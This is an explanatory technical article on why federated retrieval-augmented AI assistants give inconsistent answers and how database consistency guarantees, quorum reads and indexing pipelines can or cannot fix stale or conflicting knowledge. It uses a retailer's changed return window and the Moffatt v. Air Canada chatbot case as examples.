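# Keeping Knowledge Consistent Across Federated Retrieval-Augmented AI Assistants

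## Why two assistants can answer the same question differently

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Companies use RAG because a model's training ends at some date and doesn't cover their internal documents. Here, an assistant means a language model together with the document collections it searches before answering.

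Large organisations tend to accumulate such assistants, such as one on the website, one in the mobile app and another for branch staff. These may search different stores, or different copies of the same store, so two people can ask the same question at the same time and get different answers. Sometimes this is a fault that needs fixing, and sometimes both answers are right. The remedy depends on whether a copy is stale or the sources really disagree. A stale copy no longer matches its source of record, the place whose current content counts as official, and a better update mechanism fixes it. When two sources really disagree, the same mechanism brings the conflicting content to the assistants faster but doesn't resolve the conflict.

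### From document to answer

The system in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds to a fairly ordinary pipeline. A parser extracts the text of uploaded PDF files, and a splitter cuts it into chunks, passages of at most 1,000 characters that end where a sentence ends. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. A database stores the embeddings in a searchable index, along with each chunk's source and page. These steps all happen before anyone asks a question. When a user asks one, the embedding model embeds it too, and the database returns the 20 chunks whose embeddings are closest in direction to the question's. A reranking step reorders the 20, the system keeps about five, and a language model writes the answer with those five in its prompt.

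The index is therefore already a copy. If someone edits the PDF, the old chunk stays in the index until a program processes the file again, so even an assistant with a single store can be out of date.

The search step does not compare the claims in the chunks it retrieves. Similarity scores measure relevance to the question, not agreement between sources, as González and Díaz (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Passages with opposite claims on the same topic may get similar scores. For example, a chunk with a 30-day return window and a chunk with a 14-day one both closely match a question about returns. Among the test collections González and Díaz built, the one with the highest average retrieval similarity had the lowest score for consistency between answers and evidence.

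Resolving conflicting answers afterwards requires provenance, a record of where each claim came from, who wrote it and what it derives from. González and Díaz propose an audit that keeps a minimal form of this record. A language model breaks each document into statements, each consisting of a document identifier, an entity, an attribute and a value. A sentence about Spain's capital, for example, becomes (doc1, Spain, capital, Madrid). When two documents give different values for the same entity and attribute, the audit lists both documents.

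A store needs a version identifier, a number or timestamp that changes whenever the content does, to show which version of a document an assistant used. Without one, an auditor who traces an answer of "30 days" back to the returns policy still cannot tell whether the assistant used yesterday's policy or today's.

### One store, copies, or many stores

In the simplest arrangement, every assistant queries one shared store. In a second, each assistant has a local copy of the shared store, which is faster and keeps working during network outages but lags behind the original. In a third, several independent stores have separate owners, and each question is searched across all of them. "Federated" usually refers to this third arrangement.

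Commercial products offer both copying and live search. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, has two kinds of connector to outside data. Synced connectors index the content on a recurring schedule, while federated connectors query the source when a user asks a question, without Microsoft storing any of the content. A live query removes the lag of a scheduled copy, but it cannot resolve conflicts between two independent stores.

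### What federated systems exchange

Plain documents are the most obvious thing for sites to send. In Flower's *Federated Retrieval Augmented Generation (FedRAG)*, a worked example for an open-source framework, a server broadcasts the question to every participating site, and each site returns its best documents with their scores. The server merges them into one ranked list, either by raw score or by reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each document by summing 1/(60 + its rank) over the lists it appears in. The top eight go into the prompt. The ranking doesn't account for contradictions between documents, so the eight may disagree.

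*Federated Retrieval Augmented Generation for Multi-Product Question Answering* (Shojaee, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) presents MKP-QA, a system that answers questions about three Adobe products. It also moves documents and scores, but it first decides which stores to search. A classifier estimates the likelihood *p* that a product's store is relevant, and the system searches that store with probability min(1, *p*/τ). If *p* is 0.2 and the threshold τ is 0.4, it searches the store half the time. τ falls as the classifier becomes less certain, so the system searches more stores when it is unsure which are relevant. Each document's final score is *p* multiplied by its similarity to the question.

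MKP-QA uses randomness in choosing stores to protect against a classifier that wrongly rules one out. In the tests, it found the right document first more often than the alternatives. However, the randomness can also send the same question to different stores when it is asked twice. Shojaee and colleagues describe no step that checks the retrieved documents against one another.

Hospitals and banks often cannot send documents to a central server. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed *FedMosaic* for these cases. Each site trains adapters, which are small sets of extra model weights that encode groups of related documents. Each document gets a mask, a string of ones and zeros that marks which rows of the adapter it uses. When a question comes in, the sites send the server relevance scores and masks. The server chooses relevant documents that do not "conflict", fetches the matching adapters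 and merges them into its model.

"Conflict" here means overlap between masks, computed as the share of positions where both masks have a one, so it measures interference between parameters rather than disagreement between claims. Two documents with return windows of 14 and 60 days could use entirely separate rows and count as free of conflict, while two copies of the same policy could overlap almost completely and count as a bad pair. The sites also train their adapters once, in advance, so correcting a document has no effect until someone retrains its adapter.

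In *FD-RAG* (Gao, Yang and Li, 2026), the sites exchange question-answer pairs. A small language model on each device distils local documents into pairs, the devices upload them, and the server takes the plain union. If a new question matches a stored one closely enough, the system returns the stored answer without calling the language model. On HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that need evidence from several documents, the single-device version answered 68% of questions this way. Each pair links to its supporting evidence, but the definition of a pair includes no date or version. An old pair with "30 days" and a new one with "14 days" would both remain in the union, and the user would get whichever scored higher.

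FD-RAG's privacy option can itself introduce errors because it randomly swaps sensitive names for similar ones. At the published settings, it keeps the true name with probability e/(e + 4), about 40%. This is more likely to affect a hospital's facts, which might be sensitive, than a return window.

The system in *Beyond Raw Context Transfer* (2026) uses another format, sending a model's internal representations of the text instead of the text. The variety of formats mostly reflects the field's efforts to search private collections without exposing them and to avoid searching all of them. Chakraborty, Dahal and Gupta (2025), in *Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, mapped 18 studies and found that privacy and security formed the largest group (six studies in their table, but half of the total in their text). They list index synchronisation and resolving data conflicts among the open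 problems. More than a year later, *Federated Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still sorts current work into routing and privacy. However, the survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) names inconsistent versions as a cause of worse answers.

Contradictions between documents get more attention in research on single collections, though even there the interest is fairly recent. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for testing conflicts between a model's memory and outside evidence while ignoring disagreement within the evidence. According to *ConflictRAG* (2026), a conventional system simply joins the retrieved documents and may write an inconsistent answer without flagging anything.

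### One return window, four answers

At a hypothetical retailer, the policy team changes the return window in the shared knowledge store from 30 days to 14 at 09:00. At 10:00, four customers ask four assistants how long they have to return a pair of shoes.

The website assistant reads the shared store directly and answers 14 days. The mobile assistant uses a local copy that refreshes every night, so it will answer 30 days until the next refresh. The northern branch has a valid local rule of 45 days, and its assistant answers 45 days. A fourth assistant searches another local store, finds a staff note that reads "returns: 60 days", and answers 60 days.

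The mobile assistant has a stale copy. The northern branch's claim is correct but has a different scope, meaning the place, people or conditions for which it holds, so 45 days there is compatible with 14 days elsewhere. Differences in access can also produce different answers without an error, as when a manager's assistant can read a document that access rules hide from customers.

The staff note is harder to resolve because it doesn't state its scope. If it is a rule for all customers today, it contradicts the shared store. But its author may have meant only one branch, or last Christmas. Neither refreshing a copy nor rereading the note will settle this, so someone has to find out who wrote it and why.

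Even with four tidy stores, the assistants could still give wrong answers. A retrieval miss occurs when the store holds the right claim but the model never receives it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes evidence that the search failed to find from evidence that it found but the system dropped before building the prompt. A small change in a question's wording can cause a miss. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports an experiment with paraphrased questions on six datasets. Of all the documents retrieved for two paraphrases, only 27% to 52% on average were retrieved for both. When the experimenters gave every paraphrase the same documents, agreement between the answers on one set of trivia questions rose from 77.8 to 88.5 out of 100. Random sampling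 was off, so the remaining disagreement came from the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

An assistant can also answer from what its model learned in training. A model trained on thousands of shops' return policies can produce a plausible number without searching anything. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) describes a similar case in a deployed assistant for product documentation. Asked whether a certain product was a data management platform, the assistant searched the documentation in one run and answered directly in another. At the retailer, this would make diagnosis harder, since "30 days" from the mobile assistant could come from last night's copy or from no document at all. Only a log of what the assistant retrieved, with version identifiers, would show which.

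The last cause is random variation. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and in an agentic system, where the model plans its own searches, this randomness affects what it looks up. Gupta and colleagues put 739 questions to their assistant ten times each, with the model, settings and documents fixed. The assistant found the designated correct page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. Another page may sometimes have held the answer too, so these figures measure stability better than correctness. Of the 33,255 pairs of answers to the same question, 8,092 (about a quarter) differed in content. Differences in the searches were the largest source, accounting for 43.9% of the differing pairs.

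In 185 pairs, the two answers contradicted each other even though the runs had followed what the study counts as the same pipeline and nobody had edited a document between the answers. One run's answer was that users cannot reset a production sandbox, a kind of isolated workspace, and another's was that they can, with caution. That is roughly one pair in 180, but the figure is somewhat uncertain because a language model did the classifying and "same pipeline" covers both runs with nearly identical search queries and runs that did not search.

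### What a database guarantee can reach

Database engineers keep copies of data consistent through guarantees about what a read may return, such as a value at most an hour old. Such a guarantee covers only the path from the source of record to the retrieved chunk, so it can eliminate one of the six causes and part of another.

| Cause | At the retailer | What a database guarantee can do |
|---|---|---|
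| Stale copy | The mobile assistant answers 30 days from last night's copy | Limit how old the copy may be, or send the read to the shared store |
| Contradiction | A staff note has 60 days and no scope; the shared store has 14 | Nothing: every copy would faithfully hold both figures |
| Difference of scope or access | The northern branch has a valid 45-day rule | Nothing useful, and forcing the stores to match would erase the rule |
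| Retrieval miss | The 14-day chunk exists but never reaches the prompt | Help only where the index lags behind the store |
| Model's own memory | An assistant answers without searching | Nothing: no read takes place |
| Random variation | The same chunks yield another answer on a second try | Nothing: the variation enters through the model |

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Customers do not see these distinctions, and at least one tribunal has declined to make a customer bear the consequences of them. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But it also linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt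 bought two flights at full price, applied within days, and did not get the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called the chatbot "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and held the company responsible for everything on the site. The airline had not explained why the web page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

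Air Canada gave the Civil Resolution Tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision does not establish which cause produced the wrong answer. Rivers did not need to know the cause to order the airline to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

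## What database consistency guarantees would mean for answers

For about forty years, database engineers have dealt with errors like the mobile assistant's 30-day answer. A database that keeps copies on several machines can also return an old value, because a change takes time to reach every copy. A consistency guarantee limits what a read may return in the meantime. *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (Viotti and Vukolić, 2015) catalogues more than 50 such guarantees. One guarantee is stronger than another if it allows fewer results, and a stronger one generally makes reads slower and more likely to fail during an outage.

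To compare the main guarantees, suppose that every assistant at the retailer reads some copy of the shared store and repeats exactly what it reads. At 09:00, the policy team saves the change from 30 days to 14. The comparison leaves out the northern branch's 45-day rule and the staff note for now, because nobody copied them from the shared store.

### What each guarantee allows

Viotti and Vukolić define the guarantees through two relations between operations. Visibility determines which writes a read takes into account, and arbitration puts all writes in a single order. A read returns the visible write that comes last in that order. So a customer gets "30 days" when the 14-day write is not yet visible to the assistant's read, even though the 14-day write comes later in the order.

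Under linearizability, each operation appears to happen at one instant between its start and its end. Once the 14-day write has completed, any read that starts later must return 14 or a newer value, whichever copy it uses. Formally, a single order that follows real time determines both visibility and arbitration. Engineers often call this strong consistency, but some also use that label for sequential consistency, which drops the real-time requirement. Under sequential consistency, all customers see changes in the same order, but they could all still get 30 days at 09:01.

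Eventual consistency is one of the weaker guarantees. If writes stop, all reads eventually return the same value. Formally, for any write, each session contains only finitely many later operations that don't reflect it. That number has no upper limit, so the guarantee limits neither the delay nor the number of wrong answers. Strong eventual consistency also requires copies that have received the same writes to hold the same data. Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) provide this guarantee.

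Bounded staleness adds a deadline. With a bound of Δ, a write that completes at time *t* is visible to every operation that starts at *t* + Δ or later. Some systems measure staleness in missed versions instead of time, but Terry (2013), in *Replicated Data Consistency Explained Through Baseball*, considers time more natural for application developers. The mobile assistant's nightly refresh gives a bound of about 24 hours, as long as it never fails.

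Causal consistency restricts the order in which copies show writes, not how old their data can be. One operation happens before another if the same user performed them in that order, if the later one saw the earlier one's write, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Every copy must respect this order. Suppose a support clerk reads the 14-day rule and then writes a help article on how to post a parcel in time. Any assistant that can see the article can also see the 14-day rule, but a copy that has received neither may keep returning the old 30-day rule.

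In 1994, researchers at Xerox PARC described four session guarantees for users of intermittently connected portable computers. A session is the sequence of reads and writes by one user or program.

- **Read your writes:** a user's reads reflect that user's own earlier writes.
- **Monotonic reads:** a user who has seen a change never goes back to a state without it.
- **Monotonic writes:** every copy applies one user's writes in the order in which the user made them.
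- **Writes follow reads:** every copy places a write after the writes that its author had already seen, so no copy has the clerk's article without the rule behind it.

| Guarantee | Customers at 09:01 | Customers at 09:01 the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | 14 days, or no answer if the assistant cannot confirm the current value | The same |
| Bounded staleness (one hour) | 14 or 30 days | 14 days, or no answer from a copy that has missed its updates |
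| Causal consistency | 14 or 30 days, but 14 wherever the clerk's article is visible | Probably 14, but 30 is still allowed |
| Read your writes | 14 days for the policy editor; 14 or 30 for customers | 14 for the editor; probably 14 for customers, with no deadline |
| Monotonic reads | 14 or 30 days, but never 30 after 14 | Probably 14; certainly 14 for anyone who has already had it |
| Monotonic writes | If the editor typed 41 at 08:59 and corrected it to 14 at 09:00: 30, 41 or 14, but no copy lets 41 replace 14 | Probably 14, with no deadline |
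| Writes follow reads | 14 or 30 days, but no copy has the clerk's article without the rule | Probably 14, with no deadline |
| Eventual consistency | 14 or 30 days | Probably 14, with no deadline |

Causal consistency includes all four session guarantees, but even together they don't limit how out of date an answer can be. A time bound sets that limit, but it still allows a later answer to come from older data than an earlier one. With a one-hour bound, a customer could get 14 days at 09:10 and 30 days at 09:20 if the two questions went to different copies. In one of Terry's examples, a radio reporter reads a baseball score every 30 minutes, so a bound of less than 30 minutes keeps the reporter from going back to an older score. People in a chat may ask again after ten seconds, so an assistant would need monotonic reads as well as the bound.

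The session also has to belong to the customer rather than the assistant. A customer who gets 14 days on the website and then 30 in the mobile app has gone back to an older policy, even if neither assistant has. To prevent this, the website would have to pass on the version number of the policy it read, and the app would have to find a copy at least that new. The read-your-writes guarantee covers even less, because it applies only to the process that made the write, according to Jepsen's reference page *Read Your Writes*. It doesn't help customers, who write nothing, but it is useful to the policy editor, who might otherwise save the change, ask an assistant to confirm it, get 30 days and save it again.

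An answer that combines several facts can also go wrong by mixing facts from different times. Terry's example is a game that stands at 2–5, with each team's runs in a separate record. A strongly consistent read returns 2–5. Two eventually consistent reads can produce any of 18 scores, some of which never occurred in the game. Suppose the retailer also removes a €4 return fee at 09:00. An assistant that reads the return window from an old copy and the fee from a new one could promise 30 days and free returns, a combination the retailer never offered. To avoid such mixtures, the assistant has to take all the reads behind an answer from one snapshot, a view of the data as it stood at a single moment.

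### A branch that loses its connection

Suppose that a southern branch, which has no return rule of its own, last updated its copy at 08:55 and lost its connection at 08:58. At 09:01 a customer there asks about returns.

The CAP theorem applies here. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch formalized and proved the conjecture in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. In their proof, consistency means linearizability, and availability means that every request received by a working machine eventually gets a response. A partition is a failure in which all messages between two groups of machines are lost. They proved that, in a network without clocks, no algorithm can guarantee both linearizability and availability in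 every execution, including those in which messages are lost.

The proof starts with a network that splits the machines into two groups and loses every message between them. A user writes a new value in one group, and availability requires the write to complete. Another user then reads in the other group, and availability requires a response there too. The machines in that group haven't received the new value, so they must return the old one. This violates linearizability because the read started after the write had finished.

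The CAP theorem allows a system to be both linearizable and available while the network works, and forces a choice between them only when the network fails. People often shorten the theorem to "choose two of three", which is misleading because designers can't choose whether the network fails.

The southern branch's assistant can refuse to answer, which preserves linearizability but makes the assistant unavailable in the theorem's sense. Or it can answer "30 days" from its copy and be available but wrong. It could also add a warning: "30 days as of 08:55; I can't check for changes at the moment." Formally this is still an answer from an old copy, but what it tells the customer is true, because the window was 30 days at 08:55. A warning might not protect the retailer, though. In the Air Canada case, the chatbot's reply included a link to the correct rule, and the airline still lost.

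An outage causes the northern branch less trouble with its 45-day rule. The source of record for that rule is in the branch, so its assistant can still give the current value, while headquarters loses access to the source.

A branch must also detect when it has lost its connection. Without a clock, a machine cannot tell a lost message from a slow one. Gilbert and Lynch show that timers do not remove the conflict but do allow a useful compromise. If every message arrives within a known time *t*<sub>msg</sub> or not at all, and processing takes at most *t*<sub>local</sub>, the branch can wait 2*t*<sub>msg</sub> + *t*<sub>local</sub> for a reply and then use its own copy. The data it returns can be stale only when messages are lost.

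Gilbert and Lynch also define Delayed-*t* consistency, which limits how long the inconsistency may last. If all messages get through for an interval longer than *t*, any operation that starts after the interval must reflect every write that completed before the interval began. The southern branch could still answer 30 days during the outage, but it would have to stop doing so within a stated time after the repair.

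Session guarantees can partly hold during a partition. According to *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees*, a system can provide monotonic reads and remain available if servers withhold each write from readers until every server has it. At the retailer, this would mean that customers everywhere kept getting the 30-day answer while even one branch was disconnected. Read your writes is impossible under the strict definition of availability, because a failure may leave users able to reach only a server that lacks their latest write. Jepsen notes that this guarantee can still hold if users keep to the same server throughout.

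Outages are fairly rare, but keeping copies forces a trade-off even when there is no outage. PACELC, an extension of CAP, covers both situations. If there is a partition (P), a system trades availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it trades latency (L) against consistency (C). The second trade-off exists because a strongly consistent read generally has to contact a designated primary copy or a majority of the copies, which may be far away. According to Terry, a remote server can have up to 100 times the latency of a local one.

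The retailer's southern branch could query the shared store whenever the line is up and use its copy only during an outage. It would then favour consistency on ordinary days and availability during a partition.

The delay that consistency adds in normal operation may matter less for assistants than for web pages. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, puts a model's generation time at seconds to minutes, so a user would hardly notice an extra tenth of a second for a fresh read. But engineers' intuitions about how long a database read takes come from point reads, which fetch one record by its key. *Where Should the Vectors Live?* (2026), a study of retrieval in a geographically distributed SQL database, concludes that these intuitions do not carry over to vector search. An agent may also search several times for one answer, so a retailer would have to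 measure the delay in its own system.

### How many copies to read

A database can also control staleness by changing how many copies it contacts. Suppose it keeps *N* copies, treats a write as complete once *W* of them have confirmed it, and waits for *R* copies to respond on each read. Engineers call these groups quorums. Each copy stores a version number with the value, so the reader can take the newest value it receives.

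The read misses the latest write only if all *R* copies come from the *N* − *W* that lack it. The chance of this is

C(*N* − *W*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With three copies, one written and one read, it is C(2, 1) / C(3, 1) = 2/3. If the write reaches two copies and the read still uses one, the chance falls to C(1, 1) / C(3, 1) = 1/3. With two written and two read, the read would need two copies without the write when only one exists, so the chance is 0. In general it is zero whenever *R* + *W* > *N*, because the two groups must then overlap.

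If the retailer set *W* = *R* = 1, a customer who asked immediately after the write would have a two-in-three chance of being told 30 days. Yet *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2012) reported that this setting was widely used. It was the default in Cassandra, a popular distributed database. Riak, a similar database, defaulted to *W* = *R* = 2.

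The setting is less risky than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that the copies in each quorum are chosen at random, independently for each read and write, and that a write stays on its original *W* copies. In Cassandra and similar databases, the coordinating machine sends each write to all *N* copies but waits for only *W* confirmations. The write keeps spreading after that, so the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of a stale read. Bailis and colleagues also assume that copies may crash but never send false data.

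Bailis and colleagues used delays from production systems to estimate how quickly stale reads disappear. In one system with solid-state drives, a read had a 99.9% chance of being current 1.85 milliseconds after the write completed. With spinning disks, reaching the same probability took 45.5 milliseconds. In another system it took 202 milliseconds, but allowing this staleness reduced the combined time for a read and a write at the 99.9th percentile from 230 milliseconds to 43.3.

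A healthy database would almost certainly return 14 days by 09:01, even at the weakest setting. The mobile assistant is wrong for hours because its copy is updated only by a nightly job, and no choice of *W* and *R* inside the shared store would change that.

The formula also applies when readers can tolerate slightly old data. If each write goes to an independently chosen quorum, the chance that a read misses all of the last *k* versions is the chance of missing the latest one, raised to the power *k*. With *N* = 3 and *W* = *R* = 1, a read returns one of the last two versions with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, and one of the last ten with probability above 98%. This might be good enough for a running count of shoes in stock, but it helps little with a return window, where the previous version is the wrong answer.

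A quorum read takes the latest version among the copies it reads, even if most of them hold an older one. If two copies hold 30 days as version 7 and one holds 14 days as version 8, the reader takes 14. This works because all three are copies of one record with one sequence of versions. The shared store and the staff-note store have no common sequence, so a reader can't use version numbers to choose between them. If the reader instead asked three independent stores and accepted what two agreed on, two old notes could override the current policy.

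### Where the comparison with databases fails

In Viotti and Vukolić's model, each object has a unique identifier, and a write replaces an earlier value only if both belong to the same object. Causal consistency can order writes to different objects, but it doesn't make one replace the other. Writing 14 replaces 30 because both writes go to the same key. Facts in documents have no agreed key, so the staff note "returns: 60 days" is a separate object from the returns policy, and nothing in the database connects the two.

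This can happen even inside one store. If an employee announces the 14-day rule in a new document and leaves the old one in place, every copy of the store may be up to date and still contain both rules. The search may then rank the old one higher. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in agents with long-term memory, where a summary from months ago overrides fresh evidence because it matches the query better.

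A stronger guarantee would not help. Linearizability is local, meaning that a system composed of linearizable objects is itself linearizable. If the shared store and the staff-note store were both linearizable, the whole federation would be too, but it would still return 14 days from one and 60 from the other.

One could try to construct keys, much as González and Díaz's audit does when it reduces each statement to an entity, an attribute and a value. But a language model then has to decide whether "return window" and "refund period" are the same attribute. The format also has no field for scope, so the northern branch's 45 days would look like another write to the key that holds 14 days. A database that lets the latest write win might then apply the branch's rule to the whole country.

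Identical stores don't guarantee identical answers either. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* tested an assistant that searched a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia, so no copy could be stale. Its answers to paraphrased questions still differed, even when every paraphrase came with the same documents. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because open-ended questions have several good answers. Training the model with rewards for giving similar answers to paraphrases improved agreement without reducing accuracy or changing the store.

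*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, March 2026) argues that consistency for memory shared by several agents "has not been formally defined". It divides the problem into two parts: when and in what order an agent's writes become visible to others, and how a reader should reconcile records that conflict or are out of date. The guarantees above address only the first part.

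Yu and colleagues consider both parts harder for agents than for hardware. The records are of different kinds, such as evidence, plans and logs of tool use, and they often conflict in meaning. Dependencies between records are also mostly implicit, which weakens causal consistency in particular. If the support clerk learned of the 14-day rule in a meeting instead of reading it in the store, the database has no record that the help article depends on it. The article could then reach a copy before the rule does.

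A related post on the blog Computer Architecture Today proposes a layer that offers several levels of consistency, with stronger guarantees for outputs that agents have committed to. The layer would also need rules for conflicts, such as ranking sources or having a human decide when the stakes are high. Formal definitions followed within months, including Khan's machine-checked hierarchy of concurrency errors in June and He and Yu's proposal in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) in July.

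He and Yu accept that two models may draw different conclusions from identical input. They therefore keep ordinary linearizability for a shared log of evidence but relax it for agents' conclusions. Under their "semantic linearizability", a read may differ in wording from the latest write if the distance in meaning is at most a threshold ε. "You have two weeks" would count as a correct read of "14 days".

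Much depends on how one measures this distance. He and Yu's options include rule engines, programs that extract values into fixed fields, embeddings and human reviewers. Embeddings seem a poor choice for return windows, since a sentence that says 14 days and one that says 30 can have very similar embeddings. A program that extracts the number would be safer. He and Yu have so far tested a prototype only in preliminary simulations, and they list verifier mistakes among the faults a system must expect.

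A more basic problem is that copies can agree on a falsehood, which even a perfect verifier of agreement would not catch. Consistency guarantees relate reads to writes but don't ensure that the writes are true. If the policy editor types 41 instead of 14, linearizability ensures that every customer gets 41 at once. The mobile assistant's customers would be better off with last night's copy until the next refresh.

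### Choosing a guarantee for each kind of fact

Within these limits, an organisation still has to decide how fresh each fact should be. In Terry's baseball example, an umpire deciding whether to end the game needs the current score, while a fan who checks the season's statistics once a day can use any copy. The right guarantee therefore depends on who is reading and why, as well as on the data. A single setting for a whole store will usually be too weak for some readers or needlessly slow for others.

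For an assistant, the choice depends on the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of waiting for a fresh one. The share of stale answers is roughly the number of changes per day multiplied by the average age of the copy in days, provided the result is small and customers' questions don't cluster around changes. A copy that refreshes every night is half a day old on average, so if a price changes once a week, about 1 answer in 14 will be stale. If a wrong price costs the retailer €5 on average, the expected cost of each answer from the nightly copy is about 36 cents. Making the customer wait half a second for a fresh answer would probably cost less.

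Prices suit database guarantees unusually well because each product has a number that can serve as a key. An assistant can search a local index for the right shoe, then fetch its price from the shared data store with a point read. At checkout, this read should be linearizable. For browsing, monotonic reads with staleness limited to a few minutes are enough. If the connection fails, the assistant can quote the last known price with its timestamp, and the customer can confirm it at the till.

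A weak guarantee can be as good as a strong one if the reader knows when the data changes. Terry's sportswriter checks the score after a dinner that lasts more than an hour, so a score at most an hour old must be final. Likewise, if the retailer changes prices only at 06:00 and copies are at most an hour behind, every copy is correct from 07:00 until 06:00 the next day.

**Safety notices** need a linearizable read however rarely they change, because a wrong answer could injure someone. The estimate above would also understate the risk, since customers ask about a kettle just after they hear that one caught fire. Notices are rare, so the publisher can wait for every copy to update, which keeps reads fast. With *N* = 3, *W* = 3 and *R* = 1, no read can miss a notice once its write has completed. If one copy is unreachable, the write cannot complete, but the publisher can tell which branch holds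 that copy and phone it.

If a disconnected branch's old copy contains a warning about the kettle, the assistant should pass it on with the date, because an outdated warning does little harm. If the copy contains no warning, the assistant cannot conclude that the kettle is safe and should decline to say that it is.

**Office hours** can usually come from a nightly copy. If a branch changes them twice a year, only about 1 answer in 365 will be stale, and a stale answer typically leads to a wasted trip. Eventual consistency would be enough, though a one-day bound is better because it makes it possible to detect a copy that has stopped refreshing. During an outage the branch can keep answering, since it decides its own hours.

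The branch knows its holiday closures in advance, so if it publishes the dates a week ahead, every nightly copy has them in time. The policy team could have done the same with the 14-day returns rule. If it had published the rule two days before it took effect, with the start date attached, the mobile assistant would have had both the old and new rules in its copy by 09:00 and could have applied the right one.

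## How a change reaches every copy

After the policy team changes the return window at 09:00, customers keep getting the old answer, "30 days", until the chunks, their embeddings and any cached search results are updated. *Data Consistency in Indexing Pipelines*, a post by the makers of the indexing tool CocoIndex, sets the standard that once a pipeline has processed a new version of a document, nothing derived from earlier versions should remain in the index.

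### From the edited document to the index

The pipeline first has to detect the edit. Comparing modification times takes little compute, but it misses a changed file whose timestamp stayed the same, such as one restored from a backup. Comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from the content, catches practically every edit but requires reading every file. Deletions are easier to miss than edits because a program that checks only the files it finds won't detect a missing one, and the deleted file's chunks stay searchable.

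Next, the splitter cuts the new text into chunks. If the policy is now shorter, it may yield four chunks instead of five. A pipeline that numbers chunks and overwrites them in place will replace the first four and leave the old fifth, which might contain the 30-day rule. Other pipelines name each chunk after a hash of its text, so an edited chunk gets a new name and the old chunk remains until a program deletes it.

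The embedding model then processes the new chunks. This call can fail, for example if the pipeline exceeds a rate limit. If the pipeline marks the document as finished anyway, the old chunks remain and no later run retries the call.

Writing to the index also happens in stages. In Qdrant, a vector database (one built to search embeddings), a write first goes into a log, where searches cannot find it yet. It then waits in a queue that can hold up to a million updates for each part of the collection. Once the database applies the update, searches can find the new chunk, though they may be slow until a background process has indexed it. An optional setting keeps searches fast by leaving out large amounts of unindexed data, but this sometimes omits the newest chunks. Because Qdrant updates a chunk by deleting it and then inserting the new version, an updated chunk can also disappear from these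 searches for a while. During that gap, an assistant would find neither 30 nor 14 days and might answer 60, from the staff note.

To remove old chunks, the pipeline needs a list of which chunks came from which document. This list is often in a different database from the index, so no single transaction covers both. Suppose the old policy produced chunks 1 and 2, and the new version changes chunk 1, drops chunk 2 and adds chunk 3. If the pipeline writes to the index first and crashes before it records chunk 3, the index contains a chunk that is missing from the list. This is harmless while the policy still contains chunk 3, but if someone then deletes the policy, no later run will remove chunk 3 from the index.

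CocoIndex avoids this by making its updates in a fixed order. It adds the keys of new chunks to its list, then changes the index, and only then removes the keys of deleted chunks from the list. The list may briefly include a chunk that is not in the index, but the index never contains a chunk that is missing from the list. After a crash, the next run recomputes the desired chunks and repeats the writes, which is safe because writing the same chunk twice has the same effect as writing it once.

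Two runs can also finish out of order. If the policy editor types 41 at 08:59 and corrects it to 14 a minute later, the first run may finish last and leave 41 in the index without any error message. CocoIndex makes the second run wait for the first, but its lock works only within one process, so two servers that update the same index can still have this problem. Rejecting any write with a lower source version than the stored one would prevent that too.

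The pipeline has to clear the cache of search results last. If it does so before updating the index, a customer who asks a question in between triggers a search of the old index, and the 30-day chunk goes back into the cache. Cached answers need clearing too, though they are harder to trace to the chunks they were based on.

### Schedules, messages and comparisons

The mobile assistant's copy goes through these steps once a night. Suppose the job reads the shared store at 02:00 and puts the new copy into service at 03:00. The 09:00 change then reaches customers after 18 hours. If changes are equally likely at any time of day, the delay ranges from 1 to 25 hours and averages 13, which is half of the 24-hour interval plus the hour of processing. Changes spread evenly over a working day from 09:00 to 17:00 take 14 hours on average.

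Each failed run adds another 24 hours. If runs fail independently with probability *f*, the mean delay grows by 24*f*/(1 − *f*) hours. At a failure rate of 1%, this is only about 15 minutes, but the delay no longer has an upper limit.

An expiry time limits how long an assistant can use a local record before fetching it again. With a limit of one hour, an old rule stays in use for at most an hour after it changes, and for half an hour on average if customers ask constantly. The traffic depends on the limit rather than on how often the rule changes, so an assistant may fetch a rule up to 24 times a day even if it changes only once a year.

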